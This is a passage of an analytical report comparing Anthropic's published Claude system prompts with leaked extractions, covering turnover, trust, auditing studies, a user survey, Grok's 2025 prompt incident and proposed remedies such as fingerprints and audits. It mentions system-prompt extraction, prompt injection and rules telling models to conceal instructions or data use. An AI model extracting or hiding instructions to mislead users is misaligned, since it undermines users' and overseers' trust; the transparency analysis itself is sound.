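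Greater length, as well as an unstable record, helps explain the higher turnover in the extracted series, because longer prompts have more words to change. In the matched pairs, the extracted prompts are on average 6.6 times as long as the published ones. If Anthropic had rewritten the same proportion of both, the published figures would imply a turnover of about 8,700 to 9,400 words in the extracted series, or roughly 60% of the 15,049 words measured. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from only five recent pairs, but it reduces the excess left to explain from about tenfold to less than twofold.

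Some of that excess could come from real revisions, since Anthropic may change its tool instructions more often than its core prompt. Reordering also adds to it, because this kind of matching usually treats a moved block as a removal and an addition. If a collection is missing a release, two sets of changes appear as one step.

Such effects also occur in the published figures. Copes gives a length of 4,112 words for the November 2024 entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contains two similar sets of instructions. If the Sonnet series includes that entry, and about half of it is duplicate text, adding and then removing the duplicate would account for about 370 of the 1,319 words per step.

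### Deciding whether a rule was added, dropped or moved

Anyone who finds a change in the published text can check it in this order:

1. Search both published prompts in full for the substance of the rule as well as its wording. If it is in both, Anthropic has reworded it or moved it within the core.
2. Search the published prompts of the other model families. An earlier match means that Anthropic has brought back an old rule or copied one from another model.
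3. Look for the rule in extracted prompts for the old model, ideally from several collections and from chats with search on and off. Include the tool instructions and feature blocks.
4. Do the same for the new model. If there is no usable extraction, test the rule in new chats, and treat Claude's own account as a lead.
5. Where the rule turns up in both models, compare what it covers and in which chats it applies, since Anthropic may have widened or narrowed it on the way.

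The results can then be read as follows:

| Published text | Unpublished text, old model | Unpublished text, new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule appears | Absent | Absent | Added |
| Rule appears | Present | Absent | Moved into the core prompt |
| Rule appears | Present | Present | Copied into the core prompt |
| Rule disappears | Absent | Present | Moved out of the core prompt |
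| Rule disappears | Present | Present | Duplicate removed |
| Rule disappears | Absent | Absent | Dropped |

"Present" needs only one good extraction with the rule in it, while "absent" takes several careful ones under recorded settings.

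## What selective publication means for trust

A careful comparison can identify the instructions that Anthropic left out of the published prompts. The evidence clearly shows that the published text is incomplete, but it does not clearly show that the text is false or that Anthropic meant to mislead people.

### Is the published text false?

To show that Anthropic publishes text it doesn't use, someone would need to find a published rule that is missing from several careful extractions, all made with web search off. No published comparison has found one. In four of the five matched pairs, the extracted version contained most of the published wording, and Fable 5.1 gave Willison the axolotl reply almost word for word. The low score for Sonnet 4.6 remains unexplained, but it comes from a single unverified file, which is weak evidence that Anthropic invented a prompt.

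Publishing a fake core prompt would also be risky for Anthropic. As Willison wrote in May 2025, "you can't stop a system prompt from leaking", and Pliny extracted the Claude 4 prompt within days of the model's release. People could have compared a fake with the real prompt that same week. The leaks therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to keep the published text accurate.

Accurate text can still leave readers with a false expectation. For example, the rule of neutrality about recent events in the published Claude 4 prompt probably applied only to some chats, but Anthropic hadn't yet told readers this.

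### What did Anthropic promise to publish?

The archive is incomplete, but it is unclear whether Anthropic promised to publish more. In an August 2024 post, Alex Albert promised a log of changes to the "default system prompts", which could mean two things. If he meant the general text that comes before any feature blocks, Anthropic has mostly kept the promise, although the core prompts for chats with search on are missing. He may instead have meant everything an account receives under the default settings. In that case Anthropic has not fully kept it, because memory is on by default for personal accounts and the archive lacks the memory instructions.

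The press took the generous view. VentureBeat described the prompts as Claude's operating instructions, wrote that Anthropic seemed to be setting a new standard of transparency, and reported that AI developers were celebrating. Its list of what Anthropic still withheld included the source code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but not unpublished instructions. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* likewise said the notes would show the prompts "currently being used" in the apps.

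Anthropic's page did little to correct this impression. In an earlier version of the index page, Anthropic wrote that the system prompt gave Claude current information, such as the date, and encouraged habits such as putting code in Markdown. Apart from the word "core", nothing on the page suggested that Claude also received several thousand words about web search. The later notice about other versions is an improvement, but readers still have to learn from outsiders that the tool instructions exist.

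Willison's verdict on the archive is mixed. In 2025 he gave Anthropic "a lot of points" for transparency but, in the same passage, called the missing tool text his big disappointment. In September 2026 he wrote that he loved the published history, but that "crucial portions" of the prompt were still unpublished. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deception in either post. He writes mainly as a keen user who wants to read the rest of the prompt.

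### Did Anthropic mean to mislead?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have tried hard to hide that the published prompts are incomplete. They mention tool_search, optional features and six kinds of reminder. Claude also talks fairly freely about the unpublished text. In 2026 it gave Willison its tool descriptions and told him that its rules for ending a conversation came from an unpublished block. Anthropic could have instructed Claude to decline both requests if it wanted to conceal this text.

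Anthropic omitted entire sections, including the copyright rules and advice about an old 3D graphics library, which it had no reason to hide. One team may maintain the core prompt while others write the text for each feature, with Anthropic publishing only the core. This is a guess, but it is simpler and fits the evidence better than a plan to hide embarrassing rules. In September 2026, Anthropic also put its strictest copyright rules yet into the published text, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide such rules.

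Some evidence points the other way. The unpublished part contained the rules against admitting copyright infringement and against mentioning the user's location data. The instructions on styles included a line against discussing them. Patsakis and colleagues used a program to look for instructions against revealing the prompt, and it flagged at least one in Anthropic's prompts. Such rules can have innocent purposes, since a chatbot that keeps talking about its instructions is tiresome. It would be most suspicious if Anthropic removed a rule from the published text but kept it in force. The end_conversation rule may be an example, although Anthropic may only have deleted a duplicate.

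None of this comes close to proving that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but readers can be misled unintentionally. The historian who expected Claude to find an extremist manifesto would have been just as surprised either way. For two years Anthropic let people believe that the archive covered more than it did. That looks like carelessness, and it is a reason to want better labels on the archive but not to doubt the published text.

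### Is the missing text mere plumbing?

Anthropic's defenders could reply that readers have missed nothing important, because the unpublished text is technical. The best support comes from Patsakis and colleagues, who argue that system prompts are closer to configuration files than to statements of a company's values. Across the 407 prompts in their study, their program classed 58% of the words as tool and protocol text and about 5% as safety policy. Among the lines with emphatic words, 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content.

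This is a useful correction for people who read leaked prompts as confessions, but it doesn't mean the missing text is harmless, and the researchers don't claim that it is. They point out that a single sentence can decide a policy. A setting can also be a policy. The overdraft limit in a bank's software is configuration, but customers have good reason to care about it. Claude's limit on quotations is similar, and so was the rule that kept it away from extremist sources, both of which were in the search instructions.

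Even if 99% of the missing 17,000 words were about file formats, the remaining 170 would be enough for several rules on what Claude may tell people. The share of technical text is therefore the wrong measure of what readers lose.

As Patsakis and colleagues observe, the published prompts also look more focused on safety than the extracted ones, which probably contain more safety text in total. Someone who reads only the archive could therefore wrongly think that Claude's instructions are mostly about safety and good conduct, or that the archive contains all the safety rules.

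### Reasons for withholding text

Albert's announcement gave no reason for leaving anything out. Willison discusses the gap without citing an explanation from Anthropic, as do Patsakis and colleagues. Researchers make the usual arguments for secrecy on behalf of AI developers in general.

The main reason to withhold parts of a system prompt is the risk of misuse. Lin and colleagues accept that secrecy partly protects a product from attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email for the model to read. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) add in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that people who know the safety rules may find ways around them.

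Willison's remark about leaks is the obvious reply. Attackers know where to find the collections on GitHub, whereas ordinary users are more likely to rely on the release notes, so secrecy mostly affects people who pose no threat. The argument about safety rules also doesn't fit Anthropic's practice well, because Anthropic already publishes the rules that someone trying to get around Claude's refusals would most want to read, including those on weapons, malicious code and child safety.

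Prompt injection is a better argument for withholding tool text in particular. Patsakis and colleagues write that planted instructions mostly target a model's operational directives, not its refusal rules. With an official copy of the tool instructions, attackers wouldn't have to extract them or worry about copying errors. This can justify withholding passages that would help an attacker, such as the exact conditions that trigger a warning, but not passages that wouldn't, such as a 15-word limit on quotations.

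Developers may also want to protect their work from competitors, as both Lin's and Neumann's teams recognise. But competitors can read the leaked collections too. Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and for the browser assistant of Perplexity, a rival company. As much as 40% of the five-word sequences in one also occur in the other. The researchers stress that the overlap could come from copying or from a convention that both companies follow. Secrecy didn't prevent any copying that took place, and a shared convention would leave less to protect.

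A more practical argument for selective publication is that the prompt varies with the chat, so there is no single text to publish. Anthropic doesn't give this reason in its notice, but the notice does describe several versions of the core prompt. Even so, Anthropic could publish every block with a note on when the app adds it.

Finally, full disclosure may give people more information than they can use. In a survey of users by Neumann and colleagues, information overload was among the most common personal objections to seeing a prompt. That is a good reason to add a summary, but not to withhold the text from people who want to read it.

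### What auditors found in the extracted text

Most of these arguments would matter less if independent readers had checked the unpublished text and found nothing wrong with it. Lin and colleagues have done something close to that. They divided the system prompts of 88 products into passages, usually one sentence long, and judged whether each protected users or worked against them on eight criteria, including honesty, privacy, safety and respect for the user's choices. Their texts came from the public collections, so the Claude prompts included much that Anthropic hasn't published.

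Anthropic came out best, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Amazon was next with 42.0 protective labels. At the other end, Venice averaged 2.0 protective labels and 3.0 problematic ones. Of the 88 products in the sample, 34 had at least one problematic instruction.

The labelling took three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt eight times, once for each criterion, and proposed passages and labels.
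2. Six trained people checked the proposals. They could reject labels or add passages that Claude had missed. In a trial on 20 passages, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time.
3. Three experts reviewed what was left. They kept a problematic label only if all three agreed.

Anthropic's higher average doesn't show that Claude's users get better protection than ChatGPT's. A passage gets a separate label for each criterion it meets, so the whole sample has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. If Anthropic's prompts follow the same pattern, their average of 62.3 labels corresponds to about 47 passages. Longer prompts also tend to get more labels. When Patsakis and colleagues counted mentions of harm, they found 6,192 in Anthropic's files and 241 in xAI's, but the rates per 10,000 words were 69.0 and 65.7. OpenAI's newest chatbot in Lin's sample, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had 83 protective labels, slightly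 more than the 81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The low figure for problematic instructions is more relevant to trust, but it depends on strict labeling rules. The experts had to be unanimous, so an instruction that troubled only two of them was not labeled problematic. Lin and colleagues chose this standard because a wrong accusation could harm a product's reputation. They also set aside 29 borderline passages from 15 products. Both decisions are reasonable and applied to every company, but they make a near-zero average more likely.

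Lin and colleagues also excluded what they call core logic, meaning instructions that a product couldn't work without. They would skip an instruction to save the user's preferences with a memory tool, but would assess an added clause against saving private information. The audit therefore covers conduct rules in the tool text but leaves out most technical descriptions of Claude's tools, which is roughly the right division for judging trust.

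Using Claude as first annotator is a more serious weakness, since a model made by Anthropic was proposing labels for Anthropic's prompts. The instructions for this step named the company and product, so Claude's labels could have favoured Anthropic. Claude could also have been better at recognising protective rules written in the style of its own prompts. The human reviewers should have caught some of this, but they could see Claude's proposed labels and reasons, and people tend to notice less when the important parts are already marked. Lin and colleagues don't report repeating the step with another company's model or with the names removed, which would have been a simple test.

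Lin and colleagues' example of a problematic instruction under the privacy criterion also raises a doubt. It tells a model to use the user's information in its answers without revealing that it has done so. The extracted Claude 4 prompt had a milder rule of the same kind, about location data. Lin and colleagues may have missed that rule, judged it differently or used a file without it. An average of 0.1 means about one problematic label for every ten Anthropic products, so even one or two missed rules would noticeably change the average.

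Despite these weaknesses, the audit is decent evidence that the unpublished text isn't full of instructions to deceive or manipulate users. It checked for both, and found such instructions in other companies' prompts.

### What users want to see

The survey by Neumann and colleagues, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, offers evidence about which omissions matter to users. They sorted 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, then asked 109 English-speaking people about the topics, using examples from real prompts. Most participants used AI regularly, and only 12% had not known that system prompts existed.

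Of the participants, 68% definitely wanted some transparency and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when an AI gives medical or financial advice. When the researchers listed general arguments against disclosure, 73% accepted security as a valid concern and 57% accepted the risk of misuse. One participant agreed that transparency could be a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine", and participants overall gave the least weight to protecting its brand or shielding it from legal liability.

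Participants agreed less on what companies should disclose. The complete prompt was the most popular format, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. Participants mostly wanted summaries at the start of a chat and the full text in the settings for reference. More than half also wanted information whenever the system changed.

Participants who wanted to see only certain topics most often chose compliance and safety (20.5%) and response quality (20.2%). They least often chose deployment and operation (7.6%), which includes technical instructions about tools. Anthropic publishes much of its safety text and leaves out the tool text, but this only partly matches these preferences, because Anthropic selects passages by where they sit in the prompt, whereas the participants chose by subject. Neumann and colleagues put rules about following the law under compliance, for example, and Claude's copyright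 rules were in the search instructions for at least a year. Participants would probably be much more interested in a ban on quoting song lyrics than in a line about browser storage, even if both came from the tool instructions.

The survey measured stated preferences, and people who say they want a full prompt may never open it. It also didn't cover partial disclosure, so it can't show whether people would trust a company less for publishing part of a prompt than for publishing none.

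### What other developers publish

Anthropic is still more open than most of its competitors, but Willison's claim that it is the only one to publish its system prompts is wrong unless xAI had stopped publishing Grok's by April 2026. Neumann and colleagues took four official prompts from xAI's public repository in July 2025. They also used 17 official texts from Microsoft, but these were templates for developers, not the instructions for a Microsoft chatbot.

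In July 2025, Grok adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. On 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar but milder one, and on 15 July it told Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk. Outsiders could read each edit, with its date, in the Grok repository. If a Claude search rule caused similar trouble, they would have to rely on extractions and whatever Anthropic chose to tell them.

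### What would let readers check

Anthropic could make its instructions easier to check in several ways, some of which wouldn't require it to publish any more of the text:

| Remedy | What a reader could verify | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the tool instructions | That an extracted rule is real, and when it changed | That Anthropic has published everything |
| List the omitted blocks | How much is missing, and which settings add it | The wording of the blocks |
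| Publish dated fingerprints | That a text released later is unchanged since that date | That the app used that text |
| Allow an outside audit | That an independent reader has approved the text | The auditor's judgement and access |

Willison has asked for the tool instructions since 2025, and publishing them would do the most good. Anyone could then check an extracted search rule against the original and easily track rules that move in or out of the core prompt. If Anthropic is worried about attackers, it could publish the conduct rules first and leave out the technical descriptions.

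Listing the omitted blocks would take less work than publishing them in full, and Anthropic already publishes such a list for its reminders. A similar list for tools and features could give each block's length and the setting that adds it. Collectors would then know whether an extraction was complete, and researchers could calculate the published share of the prompt without relying on unverified files.

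A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the text is. Changing a single comma changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. Anthropic could publish a dated code for each block while keeping the block private. If it later released the text, or had to produce it in court, anyone could confirm that nobody had edited it since. A new code would also show that Anthropic had changed a block, though not how.

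Fingerprints would be much less useful for checking leaks. A match would confirm every character, but one lost formatting mark would prevent a match, and long extractions are rarely perfect. Separate fingerprints for each paragraph would reduce this problem, but people could then guess the wording of a short paragraph and test their guesses against its fingerprint. Anthropic could prevent this by adding a secret random string to each text before computing the fingerprint. Outsiders then could not check anything until Anthropic revealed the string.

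An outside audit suits text that needs to stay private. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would check them against common standards for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. Prompts that passed could receive a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a report on what to fix.

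However, a review before release would soon be out of date. Anthropic revised the Opus 4 prompt twice without changing the model's version number, and xAI edited Grok's three times in a week. The certificate could include the fingerprint of the text the auditor read. If the current prompt's fingerprint didn't match, readers would know the certificate didn't cover it. The auditor would also need to sample what the app sends to the model, because a developer could submit one text and use another.

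Neumann and colleagues suggest two further measures. The first is a change log that records what changed in a prompt, who changed it, and why. They note that within months Anthropic went from allowing some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to forbidding graphic content of either kind. A reader of the archive can see that change but not the reason for it. The second measure is a short in-app guide to the prompt, with the full text in the settings. If the settings displayed the prompt for the user's own chat, this would also address the objection that the text varies from one chat to the next.

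They also recommend continuously testing how a model behaves under its prompt, because models don't reliably follow their instructions, especially in long conversations. Auditors with access to the unpublished rules could test Claude this way, for example by checking whether it warns an abusive user before ending a chat.
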